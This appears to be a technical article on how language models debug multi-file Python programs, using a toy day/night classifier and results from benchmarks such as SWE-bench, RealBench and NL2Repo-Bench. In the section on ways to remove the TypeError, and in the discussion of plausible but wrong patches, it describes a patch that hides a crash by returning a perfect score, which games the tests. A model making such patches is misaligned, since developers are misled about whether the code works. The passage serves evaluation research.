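# How language models locate and correct execution errors in multi-file code

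## What an execution error says about a program of several files

Programmers now leave much of their debugging, the work of finding and fixing the causes of a program's errors, to language models trained on large amounts of text and source code. Usually, a developer runs the program and, when it fails, gives the model the error output. The model identifies the file and the part of it that has to change and rewrites only that part, and then the program is run again. This procedure rests on the claims that a model that writes many files in a single pass, without running any of them, will rarely make them fit together, and that finding the source of an error before changing anything protects the code that already worked. Both claims depend on how much can be learned from an error message about where the error came from, which is often less than it seems when a program has several files.

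### Files, interfaces and exceptions

Developers keep the files of a program together in a repository, a folder with a record of every change. In Python, the language used in most research on the subject, each file of code is a module, and one module can use code from another by importing it. For example, the line `from data import load_batch` fetches the function `load_batch` from the file data.py. According to the Python documentation, splitting a long program this way makes it easier to maintain. *AutoP2C* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that turns machine-learning papers into repositories, uses "module" more loosely to mean any group of related files, such as all those that prepare the data.

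An interface is what one file relies on another to provide: the names of functions, the arguments they take, and the type and format of what they return. Lin and colleagues have a model write down the interfaces before any file exists. Afterwards, one agent (a language model in a control loop that can read files, edit them and run commands) runs the code and sends the errors back to another. Many programs have no such plan, and Python itself compares the two sides of an interface only at the lines that a run reaches, so a mismatch between two files can go undetected for a long time.

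An execution error is a failure that appears when code is run: an uncaught exception, a failed import or build, or a failing test. Python raises an exception when it cannot carry out an instruction. The exception has a type, such as `TypeError`, and usually a message. It ends the function where it arose, then that function's caller, and so on until some code handles it. If none does, the program stops and Python prints a traceback, a list of the function calls that were in progress when the exception arose. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. A patch is a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

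### A program with one mistake in it

The program below classifies an image as day (1) or night (0) by its brightness. It is much too simple to be useful, but its mistake is realistic.

```python
# data.py
import numpy as np

def load_batch():
    pixels = np.array([[0.0, 51.0], [255.0, 204.0]])
    labels = np.array([0, 1])
    return {"x": pixels, "y": labels}
```

```python
# model.py
def loss(x, y):
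    x = x / 255.0
    return ((x.mean(axis=1) - y) ** 2).mean()
```

```python
# train.py
from data import load_batch
from model import loss

x, y = load_batch()
print("training loss:", loss(x, y))
```

```python
# evaluate.py
from data import load_batch
from model import loss

batch = load_batch()
print("evaluation loss:", loss(batch["x"], batch["y"]))
```

The function `load_batch` returns a dictionary, a structure that stores each value under a key: the brightnesses under "x" and the right answers under "y". The function `loss` scales the brightnesses from 0–255 down to 0–1, takes the average of each image as the guess, and returns the mean squared distance from the right answers, so a lower number is better. Running evaluate.py prints a loss of about 0.01. Running train.py (a real one would go on to adjust the model) prints this instead, apart from folder paths and the markers that recent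 versions of Python add under each line:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "train.py", line 6, in <module>
    print("training loss:", loss(x, y))
  File "model.py", line 3, in loss
    x = x / 255.0
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for /: 'str' and 'float'
```

According to the Python documentation's *traceback* page, each entry in a traceback gives a file, a line number, a function (`<module>` stands for code outside any function) and the text of the line. The most recent call comes last. Teachers at the University of Washington tell students to read the output backwards, starting from the type of error, and a course at the University of Oxford adds that most of the time the error occurred at the bottom entry. Here that advice leads to line 3 of model.py, but that line correctly divides brightnesses by 255, and evaluate.py uses it without trouble.

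The mistake is on line 5 of train.py, `x, y = load_batch()`, which was written for a pair of arrays but receives a dictionary. Python requires only that the value on the right be something it can step through, with as many items as there are names on the left (Li's edit to the *Language reference*, 2022). Stepping through a dictionary yields its keys. Yee and van Rossum (2001) noted in *PEP 234* that loops over key–value pairs were slightly more common in Python's own library, but van Rossum chose keys to match the way `in` looks things up. Because this dictionary has two keys, line 5 sets `x` to "x" and `y` to "y" without an error, and the program fails only when model.py tries to divide a letter by a number. If the dictionary had a third entry, such as a list of file names, line 5 would have failed immediately with a `ValueError`.

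The file data.py does not appear in the traceback because a traceback lists only calls that have not yet returned, and `load_batch` had already returned its dictionary when the exception arose. By default, a traceback also omits the values of variables. The option `capture_locals` in Python's traceback module would print `x = 'x'` under the last entry, which is a much better clue than the error message.

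The fault, meaning the code that is wrong and has to change, is line 5 of train.py. Running it produces a wrong program state, in which `x` names a piece of text instead of an array. The visible failure, the `TypeError`, comes later, at the crash site in model.py. Only one function call separates the fault from the crash site in this program, but in a large program a wrong value can pass through many functions before any operation fails on it.

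Calling train.py the faulty file is a judgement, though. The interface between data.py and train.py is mismatched, and nothing in either file shows which side is right. The reason to fault train.py is that evaluate.py reads `batch["x"]` and works. Without evaluate.py, changing data.py would be just as good a repair.

### What different errors reveal

Small changes to the same program produce quite different errors, some far more helpful than others for finding the fault.

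| What goes wrong | How it could happen in the example | What the output reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Failed import | train.py asks data.py for `get_batch`, which does not exist | Both files and the missing name |
| Wrong arguments | train.py calls `loss(x)` and leaves out `y` | The calling line and the missing argument |
| Wrong type | train.py passes the text "x" to `loss` | The operation and the types it received, but not where the value came from |
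| Missing key | evaluate.py reads `batch["labels"]` | The key and the line that asked for it, but not the file that built the dictionary |
| Failing assertion | A test expects a loss near 0.01 and gets 0.3 | That the result is wrong; the crash site is in the test |
| Silent wrong output | model.py counts the images with `len(x)`, and gets 1 because "x" has one letter | Nothing |

Failed imports and wrong arguments are the easy cases, because Python checks what one file imports or passes against what the other defines and prints the mismatch. The exception's type does not separate the easy cases from the hard ones, since Python raises a `TypeError` both for a call that lacks an argument and for a division of text by a number. The Python documentation's *Built-in Exceptions* page recommends `TypeError` for an argument of the wrong type and `ValueError` for one of the right type with an unsuitable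 value, but warns that nothing prevents a programmer from raising an inappropriate exception. Code can also catch one exception and raise another in its place. Python then normally prints both, unless the programmer has added `from None`, which hides the original.

Wrong output with no error message is the worst case for a procedure that starts from one, because the procedure has nothing to start from. The mistake causes an execution error only once somebody writes a test that checks the output.

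### Three ways to remove the TypeError

Given the traceback above, a model could make the `TypeError` disappear in at least three ways. The bottom entry names model.py, so a patch might go there, as a check at the top of `loss`:

```python
    if isinstance(x, str):
        return 0.0
```

Now train.py runs to the end and prints a training loss of 0.0, a perfect score, without using any pixels. The crash is gone, but the wrong state that caused it remains. The program is now worse than before, because the developer could at least see from the crash that something was wrong.

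The second candidate changes train.py to read by key, as evaluate.py does:

```python
batch = load_batch()
x, y = batch["x"], batch["y"]
```

The training loss comes out at about 0.01, and no other file has to change.

The last candidate changes data.py to return a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, instead of a dictionary: `return pixels, labels`. train.py then runs without any changes. But evaluate.py, which worked before, now stops at `batch["x"]` with its own `TypeError`, because a tuple is indexed by position, not by key. Programmers call this a regression, or side effect: behaviour that worked before a patch and fails after it. A developer who reran only train.py would see no error and assume the problem was fixed. The tuple would be a sound repair if the same patch also changed evaluate.py, but that would mean editing two files to correct one line.

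### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Whether a repair counts as a success depends on which tests are run afterwards. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the convention that much of the field still follows. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and discarded cases that would not install or run or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

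For each SWE-bench task, the model gets the issue text and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch without seeing the tests. The repositories average about 3,000 files, not counting tests. The model may not get a traceback, since an issue can be a bug report or a feature request. This makes SWE-bench harder and messier than a setting where a program has just crashed and its output is available. The developers' own fixes edit 1.7 files and 32.8 lines on average.

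The benchmark applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the code meets the requirements in the issue. Every task has at least one. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix and are used to catch regressions. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 of these per task. A patch resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks that a model resolves.

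Suppose the day-and-night program came with one test of each kind, both of which require a loss near 0.01:

| Patch | train.py (must start passing) | evaluate.py (must keep passing) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check in model.py | Fails: the loss is 0.0 | Passes | Not resolved |
| Reading by key in train.py | Passes | Passes | Resolved |
| Tuple from data.py | Passes | Fails | Not resolved |

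If the test for train.py had checked only that the script finishes, the type check would have counted as a success. Something similar happens on SWE-bench. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes its tests, and examines how many plausible patches are correct. The study's tool, PatchDiff, generates new tests to distinguish the model's patch from the developers', and on average it succeeded for 29.6% of plausible patches. These patches need further checking, but they are not all necessarily wrong, since two correct repairs can differ in behaviour that nobody specified. The researchers therefore judged the suspicious patches by hand.

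Tests can also reject good repairs. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score on that set had reached 80.9%, while the best model in the original paper had resolved 1.96% of the full benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. It found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole set. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentions, so a correct repair without a function of that name fails with an `ImportError` caused by the test. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem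 text, for some tasks. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but a few months later OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were also broken.

A resolve rate is thus a poor measure of how often a model's repairs are right. It is more reliable for comparing two methods that use the same model on the same tasks, because most of these flaws should affect both methods alike.

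*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys the many successors to SWE-bench, which add other programming languages, visual information and longer tasks. Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives partial credit instead of SWE-bench's single verdict, but a patch must still pass checks for any fault that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. The benchmark has 100 tasks, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Nearly half the tasks include control patches, some deliberately lazy or adversarial, which the grader has to classify correctly. The type check in model.py would make a good control patch. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott selected tasks that are difficult for current models, which partly explains the low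 figures.

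## Why one pass rarely yields a consistent multi-file program

The mistake in the day-and-night program is a mismatch between two files: data.py returns a dictionary, but train.py unpacks a pair. A model that writes all the files in a single pass has many chances to make this kind of mistake and is unlikely to notice it. There is reason to expect that it will nearly always make at least one. Interfaces between files have to match exactly, and the model commits to the early files before it has worked out what the later ones require. Even if each interface is very likely to match, a large program has so many that at least one probably does not. The model's knowledge of other people's code is also partly out of date, and it can find out where only by checking the real code.

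All four steps find some support in experiments, although mismatched interfaces seem to explain less of the failure than the argument suggests.

### Interfaces have to match exactly

A small difference in a function's signature can stop a Python program. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the original program defines `read_file_safely(file_path, max_size_mb=10)` and a model wrote `read_file_safely(file_path, max_size)`. Both versions limit the file size, but with the model's version, a call from another file that passes `max_size_mb=5`, or that relies on the default of 10, raises a `TypeError`.

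RealBench measures how well models write a whole repository from a design. It uses 61 Python repositories that appeared on GitHub between December 2024 and May 2025. For each one, the model gets a written description, a package diagram showing the modules and their imports, and a class diagram. The class diagram specifies the interfaces by listing the classes and functions with their arguments and return types. Li and colleagues evaluated six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, using about 50 tests per repository. Each model passed less than 20% of the tests on average.

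`TypeError`s made up 14.3% of the errors. Li and colleagues link them to functions where the model had renamed arguments, changed their types or removed their defaults, even though the design listed those arguments. In another case, two modules imported each other, and the program could not start.

The clearest evidence that written interfaces matter comes from an experiment that removed them. Li and colleagues repeated their test without the class diagram, once with models writing the whole repository in one response and once with models writing it file by file. On repositories of more than 2,000 lines, the share of tests passed fell from 13.4% to 1.6% when models wrote file by file, but only from 5.8% to 5.0% when they wrote everything at once. Some drop is inevitable with either method, because the tests call functions by name and a model without the diagram has to guess the names. The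 file-by-file score probably fell further because separately written files have only the shared design to keep them consistent, whereas a model writing everything in one response can look back at what it has already written. On the smallest repositories, the two methods lost about equally.

### Early files constrain the later ones

In a single pass, a model can use earlier files when writing later ones, but it cannot revise them. Suppose it writes data.py first. When it reaches train.py, the definition of `load_batch` is already in its context, so it can write code that reads the returned dictionary by key. But if train.py needs the name of each image file, which data.py does not provide, the model cannot go back and add it. It has to leave out the feature that needs the names, load the images a second time, or call a function that does not exist.

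Models sometimes leave out an entire file that the rest of the program needs. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, had models recreate existing Python projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of Celery, a tool for running jobs in the background, imported from a module the model had never written, so none of the tests could start.

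If early commitment were the main problem, writing the files one at a time should not help much, since the early files are still fixed before the later ones. RealBench has the relevant comparison. None of its three methods runs any code, so all three count as single-pass generation. The table gives the average share of tests passed by the six models, with both diagrams available:

| Size of repository | Everything at once | File by file | File by file, with related earlier files shown |
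|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 lines | 25.5% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| 500–1,000 lines | 7.3% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| 1,000–2,000 lines | 16.4% | 23.9% | 15.9% |
| Over 2,000 lines | 5.8% | 13.4% | 11.4% |

Writing file by file helped on the larger repositories, but mostly for models that had struggled to produce long answers. On repositories of more than 2,000 lines, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B had left out more than half of the required components when they wrote everything at once. Writing file by file raised their scores from 2.2% to 14.6% and from 0.9% to 10.3%, respectively. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which had written about 90% of the components, gained two points or less. So part of the apparent problem of order is a limit on how much these models could write at once, and newer models may not have that limit.

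In the last column, showing the model the earlier files that a new file imports lowered the average on all but the smallest repositories. This result is more surprising, because seeing those files should prevent mismatches. Li and colleagues found that the models tended to merge the old code into the new file, which broke the intended structure, and they suspect that the longer input was also harder to use.

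### Small mismatch rates compound

Suppose a program has *n* interfaces and each matches with probability *p*. If the matches are independent, they all match with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, a model would therefore produce a fully consistent program only about 37% of the time. For the same number of interfaces, the chance is below 1% at *p* = 0.95 and about 90% at *p* = 0.999.

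Treating the interfaces as independent is a simplification, and it probably makes the estimate too pessimistic. A model that is wrong about what `load_batch` returns tends to be wrong in every file that calls it, so mismatches come in clusters. If the 100 interfaces formed ten groups of ten, and each group matched or failed as a whole, the chance of full consistency would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With no assumption about how mismatches are related, a 1% error rate per interface is compatible with any chance of full consistency from 0 to 0.99. The figure of 0.37 illustrates how quickly small risks can add up and is not a forecast.

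The number of interfaces also grows faster than the program. Li and colleagues found that a RealBench repository of under 500 lines has on average 13 functions and methods, of which about four depend on other code. A repository of over 2,000 lines has on average 81, of which about 60 do. The larger repositories have roughly nine times as many lines but fifteen times as many functions that must be consistent with other code. If each of these functions had a 95% chance of matching the code it depends on, the small program would be consistent about 81% of the time and the large one about 5%.

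This argument is about everything matching at once, so how often a model gets a whole program right is a better check than its average test score. The benchmark NL2Repo-Bench has 104 tasks, each of which gives the model an empty folder and a long document describing a Python library, then runs the real library's own tests on the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate their system *CodeTeam*, with five attempts per task by Qwen3.8-27B, an August 2026 model with downloadable weights. When the model wrote each library in a single pass, it passed 33.3% of the tests on average. None of the 520 attempts passed every test, and the best passed 76.5%.

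Compounding would produce this result, but the result is weak evidence for compounding in particular. The tasks have a median of about 25 tests, and a mistake in the logic of one function would prevent a perfect score just as a mismatched interface would. Wang and colleagues also capped each response at 8,192 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and the median single pass used about 8,000, so many of these libraries were probably cut short.

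### Libraries change after a model's training

Nearly every program also interfaces with libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. A model learns about these libraries from its training data, but they keep changing afterwards. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program that answers questions about a PDF using LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. The program was about 60 lines long, and three of its import lines did not work with the current version of LangChain. The model had chosen real components, including `PyPDFLoader`, but the library's developers had since moved them to other modules.

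To find out how common this is, Majdoub and colleagues took 100 programming tasks from public repositories and had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write a file for each. Two people checked every import against the official documentation. They found at least one error in 84 of the 100 files, and 228 errors in total:

| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path to a real component | 93 | Importing `ChatOpenAI` from a module that no longer contains it |
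| Missing import | 79 | Using the library AutoGen without importing it |
| Invented component | 28 | Importing `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's library, which has never had it |
| Outdated interface | 17 | Using the old form of OpenAI's library |
| Unused import | 11 | Importing `requests` and never using it |

The 84% figure does not apply to code in general. Majdoub and colleagues deliberately chose libraries that change quickly, and unused imports are untidy but harmless. These were also single files, so the errors arose even without the need to keep several files consistent.

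The data allow a rough check on the compounding argument. If 228 errors were spread at random over 100 files, about 10 files would have none. The actual number was 16, so the errors clustered somewhat, but not enough to make a calculation that assumes independence useless. An import error also usually stops a program immediately, so a few per file are enough to make most files fail.

These errors can often be found without running the whole program. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that looks up the documentation before the model writes anything, then compiles the code and checks that the imported packages can be installed and loaded. On 300 further tasks, it reduced library errors by between 38% (GPT-5) and 55% (Mistral) compared with asking the model directly, so roughly half of the errors remained even with the right documentation available.

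A model can take only a limited amount of text, its context, into account, and this causes another kind of mistake. For their benchmark *RepoZero*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing libraries in a different programming language and included four worked examples in each request. Some of the finished programs failed on those examples, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to agents losing track of the requirements over long sessions. A single pass is much shorter, but it gives the model no chance to test the program on the examples afterward.

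### Most failures come after the program starts

The study by Pan and colleagues suggests that mismatched interfaces are not the main problem with single-pass programs, since not many of the programs seem to break on the first import. Their benchmark, RAL-Bench, has a model write each of 38 real projects in a single response from a short description of what the project should do. Of the 16 models tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, passing 43.9% of the functional tests, and GPT-5.2 passed 41.8%.

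Pan and colleagues then sorted the failures in 446 generated repositories, assigning each to one main category. Only 17.2% of the failures came from code that would not build, import or let the tests begin. The other 82.8% occurred at runtime, when the program gave the wrong result, raised an exception, hung or timed out. A typical case is DeepSeek-V3's version of a Markdown converter, which ran but disabled HTML tags that it should have left alone. This is an ordinary logic error that could also occur in a single-file program.

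These figures understate the role of interfaces in two ways. First, the models received the names of the modules and packages that the tests would import, which removed an obvious source of mismatches. In one project, which hides messages in images, GPT-5.2 passed 67% of the tests with those names and 17% without them. Second, the categories are based on when a program failed rather than why. The `TypeError` in train.py would count as a later failure because the program starts normally, even though the cause is a mismatch between two files. GPT-4o's version of Folium, a library for drawing maps, also counted as a later failure because it crashed during its tests, but the cause was a missing `add_to` method.

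In RealBench, too, most errors came from code that ran. Failed assertions, in which the code returned a wrong result, made up 54.3% of errors. Neither study separates mistakes between files from mistakes within one, so the share that better interfaces could prevent is unknown. The evidence that a single pass seldom produces a correct sizable program is stronger than the evidence for the usual explanation.

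### Planning the interfaces before writing

A model could settle the interfaces before writing the code. For the day-and-night program, the plan would need one line specifying that `load_batch` returns a dictionary with arrays under "x" and "y". AutoP2C has a model write such a plan. Other systems add dependency-ordered generation, in which a model writes each file only after the files it imports, so data.py and model.py come before train.py and evaluate.py. A repository planning graph stores the plan as a network of connected parts, and Zhang and colleagues describe the approach as sketching the repository and then filling in the code.

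A plan alone may not help much. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write an explicit plan and then follow it in stages. It scored 41.2%, against 41.8% without the plan. They suggest that a plan written once at the start cannot capture how the modules interact when the program runs.

CodeTeam goes further by using a plan that a program can check. Four agents each draft a design that lists every file, its public functions and their arguments, the files it depends on and the agent that will write it. Ordinary code then rejects any design that refers to an undeclared file or function or has circular dependencies between files. Another agent picks the best of the remaining designs. The agents that write the files are not allowed to add new ones, and they see a short summary of each interface they rely on instead of the full code. When an interface changes, the system updates the summary and can send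 the affected files back for revision. A testing agent runs the code and reports failures, for up to three rounds.

With Qwen3.8-27B on NL2Repo-Bench, this raised the average share of tests passed from 33.3% to 48.2%. Sixteen of the 520 attempts passed at least 90% of their tests, a level no single pass reached, but none passed every test.

How much of the gain comes from the contract is another matter, because CodeTeam also runs code, repairs it and uses far more computing time. Wang and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on 24 of the tasks, where the full system, with an added library of example designs, averaged 55.0%:

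| Change to the system | Effect on tests passed (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No testing and repair | −7.2 points (−10.1 to −4.3) |
| A direct plan instead of the checked contract | −5.3 points (−9.1 to −1.5) |
| Interface summaries frozen after planning | −3.4 points (−7.1 to 0.3) |
| Files in alphabetical order instead of dependency order | −2.5 points (−6.3 to 1.3) |

Only testing and repair has a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons, although the contract comes close. Dependency order has no clear effect. Wang and colleagues also gave a single agent about as much computing time as CodeTeam uses, and it reached 45.8%. Most of the improvement over a single pass therefore did not require the elaborate planning.

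*PaperCompiler* (Liu, Pham and Yoon, 2026) turns machine-learning papers into code repositories. It extracts the requirements from a paper, assigns each important one to a file, and writes a specification for every file, covering its interface and the data it passes on. The model then writes the files in dependency order. For each file, it receives the code written so far and the specifications of the files that will use that file, so it can account for later needs when writing early files.

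With OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code for 90 papers, PaperCompiler scored 4.15 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original programmers' code, compared with 3.65 for an earlier system with looser plans. A language model scored the code by reading it, and the evaluation does not establish that the repositories run. On a sample of nine papers, removing the file specifications lowered PaperCompiler's score from 4.38 to 3.92.

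Mismatched interfaces made up 4.0% of the evaluator's criticisms of PaperCompiler and 2.3% of those of the earlier system, although the specifications should prevent them. Missing core components fell from 12.3% to 6.8%, so the evaluator may have flagged smaller problems once there were fewer large ones. Even so, Liu and colleagues list consistent interfaces as future work.

Planning has the same problem of early commitment. A model writes the plan before any code exists, and the plan can leave something out just as data.py can. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this about CodeTeam, whose agents cannot add a module that the chosen design omits. A contract makes the files agree with the design, but only running the program shows whether the design works.

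### Stronger models and agents

In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The models in such tests work as agents, which run their code, read the errors and revise. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they can write several consistent files in one pass.

In *Persistent Cross-Attempt State Optimization for Repository-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RAL-Bench to compare single-pass generation with LiveCoder, a system that can run the code and repair it several times within each attempt. GPT-5 went from 38.5% in a single pass to 58.2% in its first attempt with LiveCoder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 39.3% to 67.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 43.9% to 69.2%. The older DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing in its first attempt, so running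 the code helps only a model that can use the result. Gemini reached 92.1% after four attempts, but that figure isn't comparable with the others because LiveCoder keeps whichever attempt scores best on the benchmark's own tests. LiveCoder's gains on NL2Repo-Bench were much smaller, between 4 and 6 points.

RepoZero shows which errors remain when agents can run code from the start. It has 400 tasks that require rebuilding part of a Python library in JavaScript and 200 that go from C or C++ to Rust. A task counts as solved only if every output is identical to the original's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, did best, solving 54.7% of the JavaScript tasks and 47.6% of the Rust ones. Crashes were rare, presumably because the agents had already found and fixed them, but about 40% of the programs that ran produced output that differed from the original's.

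Further testing helped here too. With the simpler of two agent setups, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 26.1% of the JavaScript tasks without extra help, 36.2% after a second agent had tested the program once and sent back the errors, and 42.9% after two such rounds. The second agent could run the original library to get the right answers, an unusual advantage that someone writing a new program would not have.

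These are the most recent scores by model. The benchmarks differ in difficulty and in what they count, so only rows for the same benchmark can be compared:

| Benchmark | Model | Can it run its code? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAL-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | No | 43.9% of tests |
| RAL-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro Preview with LiveCoder, first attempt | Yes | 69.2% of tests |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | No | 33.3% of tests |
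| NL2Repo-Bench | Qwen3.8-27B with CodeTeam | Yes | 48.2% of tests |
| RepoZero, Python to JavaScript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Yes | 54.7% of tasks fully solved |

None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, and Qwen3.8-27B is small enough for a university group to run on its own machines. The best current models would very likely do better in a single pass, and the compounding calculation gives a rough idea of how much better. If each interface matches with probability 0.99, the chance of a fully consistent program falls to one half at 69 interfaces. If the probability is 0.999, it falls to one half at 693. Reducing the mismatch rate by a factor of ten therefore allows about ten times as many interfaces for the same chance of consistency.

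## The loop of locating, correcting and rerunning

CodeTeam gained more from testing and repair than from any part of its planning. AutoP2C, which turns machine-learning papers into repositories, makes this repair stage unusually explicit, with one step that identifies where an error comes from and another that changes the code.

### The loop in AutoP2C

AutoP2C writes the files one at a time, in dependency order. For each file, a model gets a description of what the file should do, the files written so far and a condensed version of the paper. Before AutoP2C runs any code, another model checks the finished code's network architecture, loss function and training procedure against the paper.

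Lin and colleagues expect the first run to fail. In outline, the loop that follows is:

```
E = run(code)
while E contains an error:
    L = LocalizeError(E, code)
    code = CorrectError(L, code, paper)
    E = run(code)
```

`E` is the error output. `LocalizeError` returns `L`, the files and components associated with each error, and `CorrectError` returns the changed code. Both functions call a language model (o3-mini in the experiments), so either can return a wrong answer.

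`LocalizeError` gets every file, including those not in the traceback. `CorrectError` also gets the paper, because a change that removes the error could make the program do something other than what the paper describes. The correction may alter a function's interface, the structure of data passed between files, or the details of a single function.

Lin and colleagues separate the two steps to keep the changes small and reduce the risk of side effects, but they did not test whether the separation does this. They also do not report how many rounds the loop needed or any limit on the number.

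### One round on the day-and-night program

Suppose the loop starts with the traceback from train.py, which ends at line 3 of model.py. Given only the traceback, `LocalizeError` could choose only that line or the call on line 6 of train.py. The four files also show that `load_batch` returns a dictionary and that evaluate.py reads it by key. With them, a good answer for `L` would be "train.py, line 5: unpacks a dictionary as if it were a pair".

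`CorrectError` then changes train.py to read `batch["x"]` and `batch["y"]`. On the next run, train.py prints a loss of about 0.01 and the loop ends. This example has no paper to check patches against, but a short description of the program would work too. If the description defines the loss as the mean squared distance from the right answers, a patch that makes `loss` return 0.0 for text contradicts it.

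The loop can correct only the errors that its runs expose, so it can end just as easily when the location is wrong. If `L` had named model.py, the correction might have been the type check that returns 0.0, and train.py would still have finished without an error. If `L` had named data.py, the correction might have been the tuple, which breaks evaluate.py, but the loop would start another round only if it also ran evaluate.py.

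### Two earlier loops

Researchers built similar loops before agents became common. *ITER* (Ye and Monperrus, 2024) combines a neural network trained to repair Java programs with a tool that uses test results to rank lines by how likely they are to be faulty. It keeps any patch that reduces the number of failing tests, even if some still fail, and then ranks the lines again, whereas most repair systems of the time ranked them only once.

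Recomputing the ranking after a patch matters most when a bug needs changes in several places. One bug in a mathematics library needed changes at lines 260 and 297. Line 297 initially ranked 80th, and ITER considers only the top 50, so it would never have tried that line. After a patch to line 260 made some of the tests pass, line 297 moved up to first place. ITER repaired 17 of 35 such bugs, and would have repaired only 10 without the new rankings. Its main weakness was needing several failing tests to detect partial progress. Ye and Monperrus attribute 12 of the failed repairs to the bug having only one failing test.

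*Iterative Refinement of Project-Level Code Context for Precise Code Generation*, by Bi, Wan and colleagues, introduces CoCoGen, which addresses a different problem. A model may be told that a name is wrong but still not have the right one. CoCoGen checks new code without running it. When the checker reports, for example, that a class does not exist, CoCoGen turns the message into a database query, finds classes and functions that do exist in the project, and adds them to the prompt for the model's next attempt.

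Bi and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately with GPT-3.5-Turbo, on functions that depend on other code in their project. When the system searched the project for similar code but had no checker, at least one of ten attempts passed the tests in 36.3% of tasks. Adding the checker's error messages raised this to 44.5%, and then adding the database queries raised it to 46.6%. With the error messages but no project code, the figure was 41.8%. With only one attempt per task, however, the full system did no better than the version without the checker (28.0% against 28.7%).

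CoCoGen was good at removing the errors it could detect. References to undefined names fell from 5,133 to 1,042 after one round. But it does not handle failures that appear only when the program runs. It would catch an import of the nonexistent `get_batch`, but probably not the mistake in train.py, because unpacking a dictionary is valid Python.

### What AutoP2C's results can show

Lin and colleagues tested AutoP2C on eight recent machine-learning papers whose original code was available for comparison. AutoP2C produced a runnable repository for all eight. Without AutoP2C, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each did so for only one paper, the same one in both cases. On that paper, AutoP2C's program reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for o1's and 75.3% for DeepSeek-R1's.

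A program that runs and scores well can still leave out much of the original. AutoP2C's programs reached 99.5% of the original programs' performance on average, but a language model that graded how fully they implemented the original functions gave them 51.6%. For one paper on image classification, the generated program performed 22% better than the original, but its function score was 18.5%. AutoP2C also tunes settings such as the learning rate once the program runs, which may explain some of its performance.

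The comparison with o1 and DeepSeek-R1 provides little evidence about localisation. Lin and colleagues identify the baselines only by model name and mention no debugging loop for either. Each model apparently had to get a whole repository right without seeing an error message, and the earlier evidence on single-pass generation suggests that it would usually fail. A stronger code-writing model does not explain the difference, since AutoP2C used the smaller o1-mini to write the first version of every file. But any system that could run its code and react to the errors might have done much better than the baselines, with or without a separate localisation step.

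Lin and colleagues also removed parts of AutoP2C and repeated the test on four of the papers. Without the feedback stage, none of the four repositories ran. Without the stage that plans each file, all four ran, but their accuracy was 10% to 66%, compared with 80% to 92% for the full system.

Removing the feedback stage removes the comparison with the paper, the test runs, the localisation and the correction all at once. To measure what `LocalizeError` contributes, Lin and colleagues would have needed a version that still ran the code but passed the raw error output directly to `CorrectError`.

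### Feedback with and without diagnosis

*Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) makes almost exactly this comparison. Its benchmark, LEGO-REPO, has 522 Python packages from GitHub, each with at least 1,000 stars. The benchmark deletes a package's code but keeps its public interface and tests, and a model has to write the package again. The tests are part of the specification and also determine the score, so this setting is easier than SWE-bench, where the model never sees the tests.

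The score for one package is

score = (*G* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

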